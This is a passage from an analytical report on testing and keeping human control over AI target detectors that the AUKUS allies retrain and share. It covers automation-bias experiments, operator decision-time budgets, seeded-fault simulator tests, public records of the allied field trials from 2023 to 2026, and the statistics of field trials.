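Military participants responded more strongly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. It compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

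The cadets also followed wrong advice from the AI less often, in 3.9% of the easier rounds compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Training is one possible reason, but the experiment cannot separate it from other differences between the groups. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this. The cadets were also volunteers, surveyed three years after the public.

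Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure is less reliable because it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would have had about 524 rounds with AI advice in total. Selecting only contradictions should have left about half of those.

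The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the system gave no warning. These errors matter a great deal when a detector misses tanks. The AI was also wrong half the time, whereas a detector good enough to deploy is usually right. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more over-reliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' low rate of such errors may therefore underestimate the rate among operators who have used a good detector for weeks.

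### The intervention budget

An operator who correctly rejects a detection must also do so before the system acts on it. For example, an armed drone might mark a vehicle and hit it 30 seconds later unless the operator stops the attack.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| From the alert to the weapon's effect | 30 |
| The alert and image reach the operator | −2 |
| The operator works out what the image shows | −10 |
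| The stop command reaches the drone | −2 |
| The drone carries out the command | −1 |
| Left for the decision | 15 |

If jamming raises the delay to eight seconds in each direction, three seconds remain. If the link is normal but version 2 shows an unfamiliar label and the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the image, five seconds remain. An update can therefore use up most of the budget without changing the drone's speed or the radio link.

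The budget also depends on what happens when time runs out. In the example, the drone attacks unless somebody stops it, so any delay makes the attack more likely. If the drone needed approval before firing, a delay would instead mean a missed target. For a recently retrained detector, requiring approval is much safer.

### One operator and many drones

With several drones, alerts have to wait for the operator's attention. If alerts arrive at random and each takes s seconds to deal with, the average wait is

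us / (2(1 − u))

where u is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each drone sends an alert every ten minutes, and each alert takes 15 seconds.

| Alerts per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 seconds |
| 3 | 75% | 22.5 seconds |
| 3.6 | 90% | 67.5 seconds |

At two alerts a minute, the wait takes up half of the 15 seconds left for a decision. If version 2 produces 50% more alerts, the average wait exceeds the full 15 seconds, and the operator loses control of most attacks even if every judgment they make is sound. The release gate should therefore limit the number of alerts as well as the number of errors. It should also cover the longest waits, because waits rise above the average when several drones find something at once.

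Researchers estimate workload by asking operators to rate mental demand, time pressure and effort, by timing their responses to a small second task, or by recording signals such as heart rate. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of a commander who supervised a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots at the 2021 final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, although the commander completed the missions.

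This is encouraging for directing a swarm, because a commander can give one order to a group and leave the robots to carry it out. But a commander who is checking targets has to look at each detection separately. A completed mission also does not show how many wrong detections the commander would have caught while overloaded. Such studies would be more useful for assurance if they measured missed errors as well as workload.

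### What an alliance adds

Suppose C's operators trained on version 1 and now supervise B's drones, which run version 2. They have learned the wrong pattern of errors, like the workers in Marvin's game, and may never have seen a launcher label. C could require its operators to practice briefly on version 2 before they supervise B's drones, but that delays the sharing that the alliance wants.

The allies may also have different rules of engagement, which set out when each ally may use force. The same detection may allow B to attack but only allow C to keep watching. An operator who has to remember whose rules apply to which drone needs more of the 15 seconds. Getting three countries to agree on rules for swarms was a key part of the 2026 experiment, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026).

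The allies also need to decide who may stop another nation's system. If C's operator sees B's drone mark a bus as a tank and has to call B's headquarters, a 20-second call would take longer than the 15 seconds available. The allies could agree that any operator may stop any drone but only its owner may restart it. This would sometimes interrupt a legitimate attack, which B might find hard to accept when its own troops are in danger. The allies can settle that disagreement before the operation, when there is time to discuss it.

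### A test with seeded faults

None of the experiments above combined military operators, a realistic task and an unannounced update. Online workers risked a few cents, the cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody was tired, frightened or answering to a superior. A force could fill part of this gap by inserting known errors into recorded missions in a simulator, with no weapons connected.

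Operators would first work with version 1 for several days, until they had learned its habits. Testers would then assign them at random to groups:

- The familiar group keeps version 1 and sees errors of the kind it usually makes.
- The unannounced group switches to version 2 without being told and sees new kinds of error.
- The briefed group makes the same switch after seeing images on which the two versions disagree.

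A gap between the familiar and unannounced groups would show the combined harm from a silent update and its new errors. If the briefed group did better than the unannounced group, the briefing would be worth giving.

The seeded faults should cover each part of human control. They could include a tank labelled "launcher", a tank in plain view with no label, a bus labelled "tank", a snow scene outside the operating envelope, and a stop command that the simulated drone ignores. For each fault, the simulator would record whether and how the operator reacted, and how many seconds it took. Most outputs must be correct, and testers should count how many correct outputs the operator overrules.

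Faults in the experiment must also be rare, because people who see an error every few minutes start looking for errors. If one output in 100 is wrong and alerts arrive twice a minute, an operator sees a fault about every 50 minutes. Operators are probably on guard after their first fault, so their response to the first one is the best measure of performance in service. By the calculation used earlier for tanks, 29 operators who all stop their first fault in time would support a claim that at least 90% of such operators would do so. Testing 29 operators takes about 24 hours of operator time for each group.

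A perfect result is unlikely. If 20 of the 29 succeed, the true rate probably lies between about 50% and 85%. That range is too wide for a precise claim but enough to reject the assumption that operators catch nearly everything. A force could not repeat the test after every retraining, but it could run it once for each type of update, such as adding a class, and insert occasional faults into routine simulator training between tests. It should not insert faults during live operations, where a false alert could distract the operator from a real one.

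A simulator cannot reproduce the fear of being shot at or the pressure to protect one's own troops, so supervising the system may be harder in combat. Failure in the simulator is therefore strong evidence that operators would also fail in combat, but success is weaker evidence that they would succeed there.

### Whether more automation would reduce errors

People also make mistakes that a machine would have prevented. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the usual example of the opposite failure, in which people relied too much on automation. If errors like the one on the Vincennes are common, giving operators more power to overrule the machine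 could lead to more deaths.

Supervision reduces errors only if the operator corrects more than they introduce. Suppose the detector misidentifies 40 vehicles in 1,000. An operator who corrects 20 of those errors and wrongly overrules 15 correct identifications brings the total down to 35. If an unannounced update causes the operator to correct only ten, the total rises to 45, and the detector would have done better alone. A force should therefore measure the performance of the operator alone, the detector alone, and the two together on the same scenes.

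A lower total of errors is still not enough to justify removing the operator, because some errors are much worse than others. Missing five fewer tanks does not compensate for attacking a bus. A faulty version on 20 drones may also repeat an error, misjudging every bus of a given type until somebody notices, where a tired operator may misjudge only one.

Automation is easiest to defend where it can only prevent an attack. If the drone needs both the detector's identification and the operator's approval to attack, either can stop a wrong attack, and an operator who misreads the screen under stress cannot fire alone. However, the drone will miss more targets, and crews under fire may press for a way to bypass the requirement. The protection also weakens if the operator approves whatever the detector identifies, so the force still has to measure how often operators reject the detector's wrong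 identifications.

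## What happened in the allied field trials, 2023 to 2026

Between April 2023 and October 2026, the AUKUS partners tested parts of the retraining loop with real aircraft, vehicles and crews. Trade reports such as Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* largely repeat the three governments' short news releases. The governments usually name the place and some of the equipment, and often mention what the partners shared, but they give no error rate for any model.

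The trials grew out of British-American work. In November 2022, 30 specialists took the two nations' AI Toolbox to Project Convergence 22, a US Army-led experiment at Fort Irwin in the Californian desert. According to the UK government, they trained models during the trial to recognise enemy vehicles in surveillance video from both countries. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says the toolbox included a test and evaluation process. Four weeks later, part of the team used the toolbox on Salisbury Plain in England. Moving from a desert to an English winter is a large distribution shift, so accuracy before and after retraining would have shown how well the process works. Neither government has published those figures.

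### Upavon, April 2023

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States held the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon Airfield in Wiltshire. Officials from the three governments watched on 28 April 2023. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors took part.

The drones were the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian CT220, and the ministry names no American aircraft. The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a Viking robotic vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90 troop carrier of Eastern Bloc design. The ministry does not say which of these carried sensors and which were targets, though the Abbot and the OT-90 were presumably targets.

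The three teams developed joint models, flew them on different nations' drones and passed updated versions to one another. Hugh Jeffrey, an Australian deputy defence secretary, said he saw models "rapidly updated at the tactical edge to incorporate new targets". Adding new targets, like adding the launcher to the shared detector, is the kind of update that caused the most regressions in the experiments by Yan and colleagues.

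The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called the flights an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance mission, and no government mentions an attack, real or simulated. The British ministry says the teams applied test and evaluation processes but gives no results. It also does not say who checked the detections, how long an update took or whether any nation could refuse one. British and Eastern Bloc vehicles were on the same site, so the teams could have counted how often each model confused the two, but they have not released any such count.

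### What "retraining in flight" meant

The British and Australian governments both claimed a world first for retraining models in flight. Three different procedures could fit that description.

| Procedure | What happens during the flight | What testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on board | The drone's own computer changes the model's weights | The training method, but not the finished version before use |
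| Training on the ground | A ground team retrains the model and sends the new weights to the drone by radio | The finished version, if time allows |
| Switching models | The drone carries several finished models and changes from one to another | Every version, before take-off |

Switching models would not be retraining in the strict sense, but an announcement could describe it loosely that way.

Training on the ground is the most likely explanation. Dstl, which organised the Upavon trial, had used that procedure on Salisbury Plain four months earlier, and Blue Bear supplied technology for both trials. The updates at Upavon added new targets, so somebody probably had to label those targets in the training images, which is easier at a desk than through a drone's controls. It is also practical to send a small retrained model by radio. A detector with three million weights, stored at two bytes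 each, takes up six megabytes and can be sent in 48 seconds over a one-megabit-per-second link.

The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* also takes the claim to mean reprogramming algorithms and uploading them to drones during a mission. It notes that details of the trial are limited, so its reading is an interpretation of the press releases, not independent evidence. Savage's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial* says the teams modified the models "in flight", which is equally ambiguous.

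The claim of a world first at Upavon raises doubt about whether the trial used the same procedure as earlier updates. Dstl had described the Salisbury Plain update only as a first for the UK, and according to The War Zone, the US Air Force had already updated target recognition algorithms on a U-2 spy plane in flight. The procedure at Upavon may have been the same, and new only because three nations did it together, or some training may have happened on board.

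No public source settles the question. Dstl could settle it by stating which computer ran the training and whether anyone tested the new weights before the drones used them. The second answer matters more for assurance, because training on the ground is safer only if the team tests the result.

### TORVICE

Australia hosted the next trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE). Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, published in February 2024, does not give its dates. British and American autonomous vehicles carried out missions such as route reconnaissance while Australia attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation.

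Dstl does not mention shared models or retraining, or describe what the vehicles' operators did during the attacks. It reports "a large number of missions" but not how many there were or how many failed.

TORVICE tested attacks on vehicles in use, not on training data. Its results could still help evaluate runtime monitors, because the partners had a chance to measure how often false navigation signals lead a vehicle across a geofence without the monitor detecting the crossing.

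### Project Convergence Capstone 4, early 2024

The partners next tested retraining at Project Convergence Capstone 4, another experiment led by the US Army. *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* (Savage and Majumdar) dates the experiment to February and March 2024. *AUKUS partners takes further steps in co-ordinated autonomy and AI-enabled operations* (Felstead, 2024) places the AUKUS part in California in March.

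Several drones from each nation flew in the same airspace. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes one sequence in detail:

1. A British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces and adjusted its search as data came in.
2. A second drone took high-resolution images to confirm what the first had found.
3. A map application sent the information to an operations centre.
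4. A person with the title "AI officer" checked it and authorised an attack.
5. An Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike.

This is the clearest public description of human control in any of the AUKUS trials. The drone could not strike until a person approved. The description does not cover how the AI officer performed, and it would fit an officer who approved everything as well as one who studied every image. To tell them apart, the partners would have to publish how many detections the officer rejected, how many of those rejections were right and how long each decision took.

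Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says the drones allow an operator to "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The strikes were simulated (Australian Department of Defence, 2024), so the trial tested finding a target and authorising an attack, but not releasing a weapon.

Neither government says how often the AUKUS team on the ground released a retrained model to the drones. Saab, which owns BlueBear, says the drones' software can "hot-swap" AI from any supplier, meaning a force can replace one model with another without rebuilding the rest of the system. *AI-Enabled Autonomous UAS Swarms Showcased in AUKUS Trials* (Mackenzie, 2024) reports that the same software let one operator command a swarm of different drones. These company claims explain how a new model could reach a drone quickly, but they include no test results.

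Kimberly Sablon, who was responsible for trusted AI and autonomy at the US Department of Defense, said the three nations could now use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. This flexibility makes testing harder. If each nation contributed one dataset, one model design and one type of drone, there would be 27 combinations. Supporting a 1% miss rate for each combination would take 299 trials without a miss, or 8,073 trials in total. A force could reduce that number by approving only the combinations it needs, or by providing evidence that some behave alike.

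The published figures are headcounts. Around 500 British Army personnel took part in the wider exercise, and the British team for the swarm work numbered 40. Dstl says AI reduced the time it took to identify targets and claims significant improvements since Upavon, but gives no figures for either. It says the forces will adopt the technology "once proven" but has not said what would count as proof. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS partners demonstrated ‘real-time’ AI tests at US Army’s Project Convergence* (2024) points out that Dstl set no date for adoption.

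### Talisman Sabre, July 2025

At Talisman Sabre, a multinational exercise in Australia, the partners tested AI on two tasks. The first was the submarine hunting described earlier, aboard an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft.

The algorithms predated the flight. In late 2023, Dstl announced that British algorithms had processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. In March 2025, the partners took their algorithms to Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. Michael Moore, the Australian project lead, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) that the team had "tested new iterations of these algorithms against each other". He seems to mean at Black Widow.

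A release gate requires a direct comparison of versions, which is more useful if the team ran them on the same recordings. The department does not say which version performed best, or whether that version missed any submarines that an older one had found. It also does not say where the team retrained the algorithms, or whether it changed them during Talisman Sabre.

Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the officer responsible for the ethical and safe use of the AI, said that "AI is a helper, not a decider" and that the P-8A's operators are always in control. The department claims that the algorithms let crews find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. It does not report how much time they save or how many false alarms they produce, and speed alone does not show that they identify submarines accurately.

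In the second job, autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea had to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at the Shoalwater Bay Training Area in Queensland. According to the Australian Department of Defence, personnel from the three nations carried out surveillance and simulated strikes directed by a military headquarters. The department does not name the systems, mention any retraining or say how long they delayed the landing. It also does not say which decisions the headquarters made and which it left to the operators.

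### The Army Warfighting Experiment, March 2026

The fullest public accounts of allied field retraining concern the British Army's annual experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. The Australian Department of Defence published Kwok's remarks about retraining that June. Soldiers, scientists and engineers from the three nations worked near Copehill Down for three weeks. The British Army says they spent the first two weeks preparing and planning, then took turns flying missions in the third.

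The experiment therefore had only about a week of flying to test data exchange between the three swarms. Because the nations took turns, it may also have avoided some problems of flying together, such as two swarms crossing the same airspace or two operators chasing the same vehicle. Drones from all three nations had shared the airspace at Capstone 4, but neither government says whether they did in this experiment.

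#### The drones and their operators

Operators gave the drones an area to search and a type of mission. In the Australian Department of Defence's account, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, called the system "a pretty simple AI software" and said it divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent images back to the operator's device. A senior Australian officer said in the same account that autonomous systems were "no longer experimental". Smith's description is more useful for assurance because it names the tasks the software performed.

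Earlier exercises had used two drones at a time, and this one used up to six. Going from two drones to six raises the number of pairs that could collide or search the same ground twice from one to 15. More drones also give the operator more work. If each of six drones sends one image a minute and the operator needs ten seconds to judge each image, the operator has no time for anything else. If each drone sends one image every ten minutes, the operator is busy only 10% of the time. Neither government has published the image rate, so the workload is hard to judge from the number of drones.

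The missions took place in almost constant rain, and the final ones were assessed to test the operators' effectiveness and the system's technical limits. The governments have not released the results, which probably contain the evidence most useful here.

#### The shared hub

A shared command hub let the partners exchange mission and sensor data in near real time. A British swarm sends the information it collects to a British server, which passes it on to the American and Australian servers. This requires common data formats, which the British Army's project lead compared to a shared human language.

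Routing everything through national servers lets each country filter what it releases and record what it receives. But fast sharing also spreads mistakes. If a British drone labels a bus as a tank, all three headquarters may see a tank within seconds. Someone who sees the same tank on three national displays could mistake one sighting for three independent ones. To prevent such errors, each report needs to identify the drone and model version that produced it, and a correction has to reach everyone who received the original. The governments do not say whether the hub meets either requirement.

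#### Images, confirmation and retraining

The partners also pooled training images. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards, a British regiment, said the soldiers had entered "a significant number of images of battlefield items" and called the work "a mammoth task". The British Army gives no total but says that AI needs thousands of images to identify objects reliably. If labelling one image takes 30 seconds, labelling 5,000 takes about 42 hours. A force that wants to retrain between missions has to give that work to soldiers who are also flying drones, or use fewer images.

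The Australian department says repeated confirmation made the models better at spotting targets in woodland. That could mean they found more of the vehicles, raised fewer false alarms, or both.

Confirmation by soldiers is better at reducing false alarms than at finding missed vehicles. Suppose 100 vehicles are hidden in a wood, and the drones flag 60 of them along with 40 bushes. Soldiers confirm the vehicles and reject the bushes. After retraining, the drones flag the same 60 vehicles and only five bushes. The share of correct detections has risen from 60% to 92%, and the operators have less to check, but the detector still misses 40 vehicles. To measure whether it misses fewer after retraining, testers need a list of where every vehicle was, which they can easily make on a training area because their own side parked the vehicles.

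Many English trees are bare in March, and the same vehicles may be much harder to see in June, when the trees are in leaf. A detector refined in those woods in March could perform worse by June, even if nobody changed it.

Kwok's statement is the most direct evidence that this experiment combined field retraining with model exchange. It does not mention retraining on board the drones. Neither government says how many versions the teams released, what tests a version had to pass or whether the recipients retested it.

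ANVIL, a related British system, gives a rough idea of how quickly models can be retrained. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes it as a computer vision system that builds on the AUKUS technology and lets soldiers develop the models themselves. It works alongside a ground control station and can adapt to new targets within 24 hours. Dstl does not say whether the 24 hours include collecting the images, labelling them and testing the result, but this is the only retraining time that Dstl or its partners have published for this family of systems. It suggests that models would be updated on a daily cycle rather than in mid-flight. Three British Army units are now receiving the equipment to become familiar with it.

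#### Rules for three nations

The British Army says the experiment also examined how to keep people in control. Its team compared a swarm to a soldier who needs clear orders about what is and is not allowed before acting. The three nations had to agree on those rules.

The Army has not published the rules, so it is unclear whether they settled practical questions such as whether an Australian operator may stop a British drone. The accounts describe searching for targets and sharing information, not attacking. Rules for a search can be short, covering for example where the drones may fly and what they may record. Rules for an attack would also have to cover differences in national law and policy, so agreement on search rules would not show that the three nations can agree on attack rules.

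For the 2027 experiment, the Army plans to mix real drones with virtual ones to imitate a swarm of the size it might use in combat. This could test an operator's workload with far more than six drones, at little extra cost. But the virtual drones would have to make errors like those of real detectors, or the operators would practise handling mistakes they will never see in service.

### Maritime Big Play, 2024 to 2026

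Maritime Big Play is a series of exercises with uncrewed vessels and other naval systems. The published accounts are mainly about control and communication and do not mention retraining or exchanging models. The exercises are still relevant to human control because one nation's operators took charge of another nation's systems.

In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. Distance alone need not make this unsafe, because a signal takes about 0.06 seconds to travel 12,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a tiny part of the 30 seconds in the earlier example. Lost connections and slow handovers are likely to matter more, but the Australian Department of Defence gives no figures for either. In July 2025, the partners worked with Japan to send tasks to a large underwater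 vehicle by sound, which is much slower than radio.

In late 2025, more than 200 people tested around 30 technologies on Australia's east coast. Companies adapted their systems during the exercise. If they changed the software, results from the first and last days may come from different versions, and testers should check before combining them.

The next exercise took place off San Diego in October 2026. The Vanguard USA reported that it would run from 5 to 25 October and involve more than 40 technologies, with live fire in scenarios for strike, resupply under attack and undersea warfare. The strikes at Capstone 4 and Talisman Sabre had only been simulated. The outlet did not report which systems fired, whether they used AI to choose targets or who authorised the shots. It also reported that the US Navy had not named the technologies or said when it would share results.

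The British government released more about its own part. The UK Ministry of Defence reports in *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* that Britain led the anti-submarine work and contributed 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets. It also announced that Britain will lead development of three payloads for the partners' underwater vehicles, including a sonar and a sensor for hunting submarines, available from 2027. If all three fleets collect data with the same sensors, one cause of distribution shift between partners will disappear. The ministry gives no detection rates from the exercise.

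### NATO exercises and the X-62A

Other allied exercises have tested parts of the same loop. Dstl says it demonstrated Reactive ISR at a NATO exercise, Innovation Continuum SHINE. The system creates and assigns tasks for surveillance drones and other sensors as targets appear. This resembles the way the swarm on Salisbury Plain divided its search area, but Dstl does not mention exchanging or retraining models at the exercise.

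DARPA has disclosed much more about its tests of the American X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for testing. It used the aircraft to fly machine-learned pilots trained in simulation. DARPA said the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights led up to practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take control at any time, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights.

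Engineers revised the X-62A's software between flights, so they could match the results of each flight to a particular version. How often the safety pilot had to take over was also an easily understood measure of human control. The AUKUS partners could likewise publish a list of software versions and a count of human interventions for their trials without revealing how their detectors work.

The X-62A is a limited comparison because it was one aircraft under one nation's rules, so its engineers did not have to test a model that an ally had trained on data they could not see. DARPA also withheld who won the dogfights. The number of lines of code changed measures how much work the team did, but not whether the changes made the aircraft safer.

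### What the public record contains

The table lists what the organisers have published about each trial and one unpublished figure that would help to assess it.

| Trial | What the partners shared | Retraining | Human role | Published figures | Useful figure not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upavon, England, April 2023 | Data and models | Claimed "in flight"; location of training unclear | Not described | More than 70 people | Accuracy on old targets before and after adding new ones |
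| TORVICE, Australia, reported February 2024 | Test missions and attacks; no shared models mentioned | None mentioned | Not described | None | Share of missions that failed under attack |
| Capstone 4, United States, February and March 2024 | Data, models and control of drones | By a team on the ground | "AI officer" approved simulated strikes | About 500 British Army personnel in the wider exercise; British swarm team of 40 | Wrong detections that the officer rejected and approved |
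| Talisman Sabre, P-8A flight, July 2025 | Sonobuoy data and algorithms | New versions compared; place and time of retraining not stated | Crew made the decisions | None | Time saved and false alarms |
| Talisman Sabre, simulated landing, July 2025 | AI and autonomous systems | None mentioned | A headquarters directed simulated strikes | None | Landing forces missed |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, England, March 2026 | Mission data, training images and models | In the field, with repeated human confirmation | Operators set search areas; three nations agreed on rules | Three weeks; up to six drones, compared with two before | Vehicles missed in woodland before and after retraining |
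| Maritime Big Play, Australia and United States, 2024 to 2026 | Data and remote control | None mentioned | Operators controlled other nations' systems | More than 200 people and about 30 technologies in 2025; more than 40 technologies in 2026 | Lost connections and time to regain control |
| X-62A, United States, 2022 to 2023 | No exchange between nations | Software revised between flights | Safety pilot on board | 21 flights; more than 100,000 changed lines; no takeovers in the dogfights | Results of the dogfights |

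## What a field trial can and cannot establish

Even if the governments released every missing figure from the AUKUS trials, the figures would be hard to interpret without knowing how the organisers had set up each trial. The same count of detected vehicles may support a strong conclusion or almost none, depending on whether the organisers wanted to show the system working, find out what a change does, or check whether ordinary crews can use it.

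### Demonstrations, experiments and operational tests

A demonstration shows that something can work. If a drone receives a retrained detector in flight and then finds a launcher, the radio link, the file format and the onboard computer have worked together at least once. In *Wotan's Workshop*, a study of military experiments before the Second World War, McCue (2002) calls an event a demonstration if it has only one possible outcome, or several that nobody can tell apart. An experiment needs an event that can turn out in different ways, a question with different possible answers, and a rule that matches outcomes to answers, normally agreed beforehand. With litmus paper, for example, red means acid and blue means base. McCue calls an event an exploration if people decide what its outcome means only afterwards.

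Experiments can also establish causes. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008), an article for military testers, sets four requirements. The unit must be able to use the new equipment, and the experimenters must be able to detect a change in the results, isolate its cause and relate the findings to real operations. No single experiment can fully meet all four, because tight control makes causes easier to isolate but the trial less like combat.

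US law, as published by GovInfo, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the US Air Force, contrasts this with developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specification. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, operational testing of a major American weapon cannot begin until the Pentagon's director of operational testing approves the plan in writing. The director must later report whether the tests were adequate.

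| Kind of trial | Question about the shared detector | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Can the retrained version find a launcher at all? | It can work in the conditions shown | How often it works, and why |
| Experiment | Did retraining cause it to find more launchers? | This change caused this difference in the trial | Whether crews in combat would see the same benefit |
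| Operational test | Can ordinary crews find launchers with it in time to act? | People like these can do this mission with this version in similar conditions | Later versions, other missions and other conditions |

A trial's name does not reliably show what kind of trial it is. A tutorial from I/ITSEC, an American conference on training and simulation, lists "demonstration experiments" among the three main types that the US military uses, alongside hypothesis-testing and discovery experiments. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes experimentation as a process of discovery and says that it is not about certification. The public accounts of the AUKUS trials best fit McCue's demonstrations and explorations, because none gives a question with criteria the partners had set beforehand. The unpublished plans may contain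 both.

### What trials reveal that laboratories miss

A field trial can reveal problems that a benchmark score does not reflect. Rain can cover the lens, the link can drop halfway through a model transfer, and soldiers may label images at night after a day of flying. One nation's software may reject another's map coordinates, or an operator may not know that the list of labels has changed.

Field trials matter because the retraining loop has many steps, and a laboratory that tests only one step does not measure how often the whole loop works. If collecting, labelling, sharing, retraining, testing and distributing each work 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole loop works only 74% of the time.

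Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most military experiments is that the new equipment was not ready. The software may not perform as advertised, or the soldiers may have had too little training. This disappoints the organisers, but a force needs to learn about these problems before it depends on the loop.

A trial can also refute a claim with very little data. If a drone crosses its geofence once, the claim that it always stays inside is false. Refuting a claim about a rate takes a few more failures. One miss in 60 independent vehicle passes is compatible with a miss rate of 1%, but three or more misses would happen only about 2% of the time at that rate.

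Testers still have to find out what failed. A poorly trained crew can get bad results from a good detector, in which case the crew needs more training. The failure should stay in the results even then, because it counts against the claim that this crew could use this system.

### From the trial to the operation

A force that relies on a trial result makes several assumptions, any of which could be wrong. It assumes that the operation will use the same version of the system in similar conditions, and that the trial included enough independent cases, measured the right things and tested the system against a realistic opponent.

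The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy calls results for a system that learns in use "only a snapshot". The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The National Academies want evaluators to check a retrained model under both the previous and the newly observed conditions. A trial that shows version 2 finding launchers therefore covers only half of that check.

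A field trial cannot test every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, enemy actions and other factors could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Careful planning can reduce the number of tests needed. For example, seven factors with two settings each, such as snow or no snow and netting or no netting, make 128 combinations, but a standard plan of eight flights covers every pair of settings for any two factors. That plan could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

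Trials also use stand-ins for real equipment. McCue describes a US Navy school that taught officers to direct fighters by using tricycles in place of aircraft, and the school also produced new knowledge. General William Mitchell's ship-bombing experiment used real aircraft and a real ship, yet one or two artificial conditions may have led to a wrong conclusion. Artificial conditions matter if they could change the result, and the target's appearance certainly could change the result for an image detector. A hired truck can stand in for a launcher when crews practise radio procedures, but a detector's success in finding the truck is poor evidence that it would find the launcher.

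A field trial that uses the right types of vehicles can still give a misleading result if it uses them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the detector finds 90% of tanks and labels 2% of civilian vehicles as tanks.

| Place | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Correct tank reports | False tank reports | Share of reports correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training area | 50 | 50 | 45 | 1 | 98% |
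| Main road | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 31% |

The detector is equally good in both places. Testers should therefore publish the error rates for tanks and civilian vehicles separately, so that a force can calculate what to expect from the traffic in its own area.

The opposing side in a trial rarely has as much freedom as a real enemy. In one of the US Navy's exercises between the world wars, the aircraft carrier *Lexington* ran into opposing battleships that would surely have sunk it. According to McCue, the organisers ruled it only "damaged" so that the rest of the exercise could go ahead. Organisers of a drone trial have a similar reason to restrain the opposing side. If it jams every link on the first morning, hundreds of people have nothing to do for the rest of the week. Limiting the jamming is sensible for training, but the results then show only how the drones perform under limited jamming.

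### Why 6,000 frames can be worth only 119

Drone video produces many images but few independent cases. If testers film 60 vehicle passes and take 100 frames from each, they have 6,000 frames. Neighbouring frames show the same vehicle from almost the same angle in the same light, so a detector that gets one right will probably get the next one right.

Statisticians describe this with the within-pass correlation, r. It is 0 if results from the same pass are no more alike than results from different passes, and 1 if every frame in a pass gives the same result. With n frames in total and m frames per pass, the equivalent number of independent frames is about

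n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, this comes to 6,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 119.

Suppose the detector labels 95% of the frames correctly. If the testers treat all 6,000 frames as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.4% to 95.6%. If they treat them as equivalent to 119 independent frames, it runs from about 91% to 99%. A force that requires at least 93% accuracy would approve the detector based on the first interval but would need more evidence based on the second.

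Extra frames from the same passes soon stop helping.

| Passes | Frames per pass | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 109 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 119 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 120 |
| 120 | 50 | 6,000 | 235 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 1,091 |

At 30 seconds per label, labelling 600 frames takes five hours and labelling 6,000 takes 50 hours. The extra 45 hours would add the equivalent of ten frames, so the soldiers' time is better spent flying more passes.

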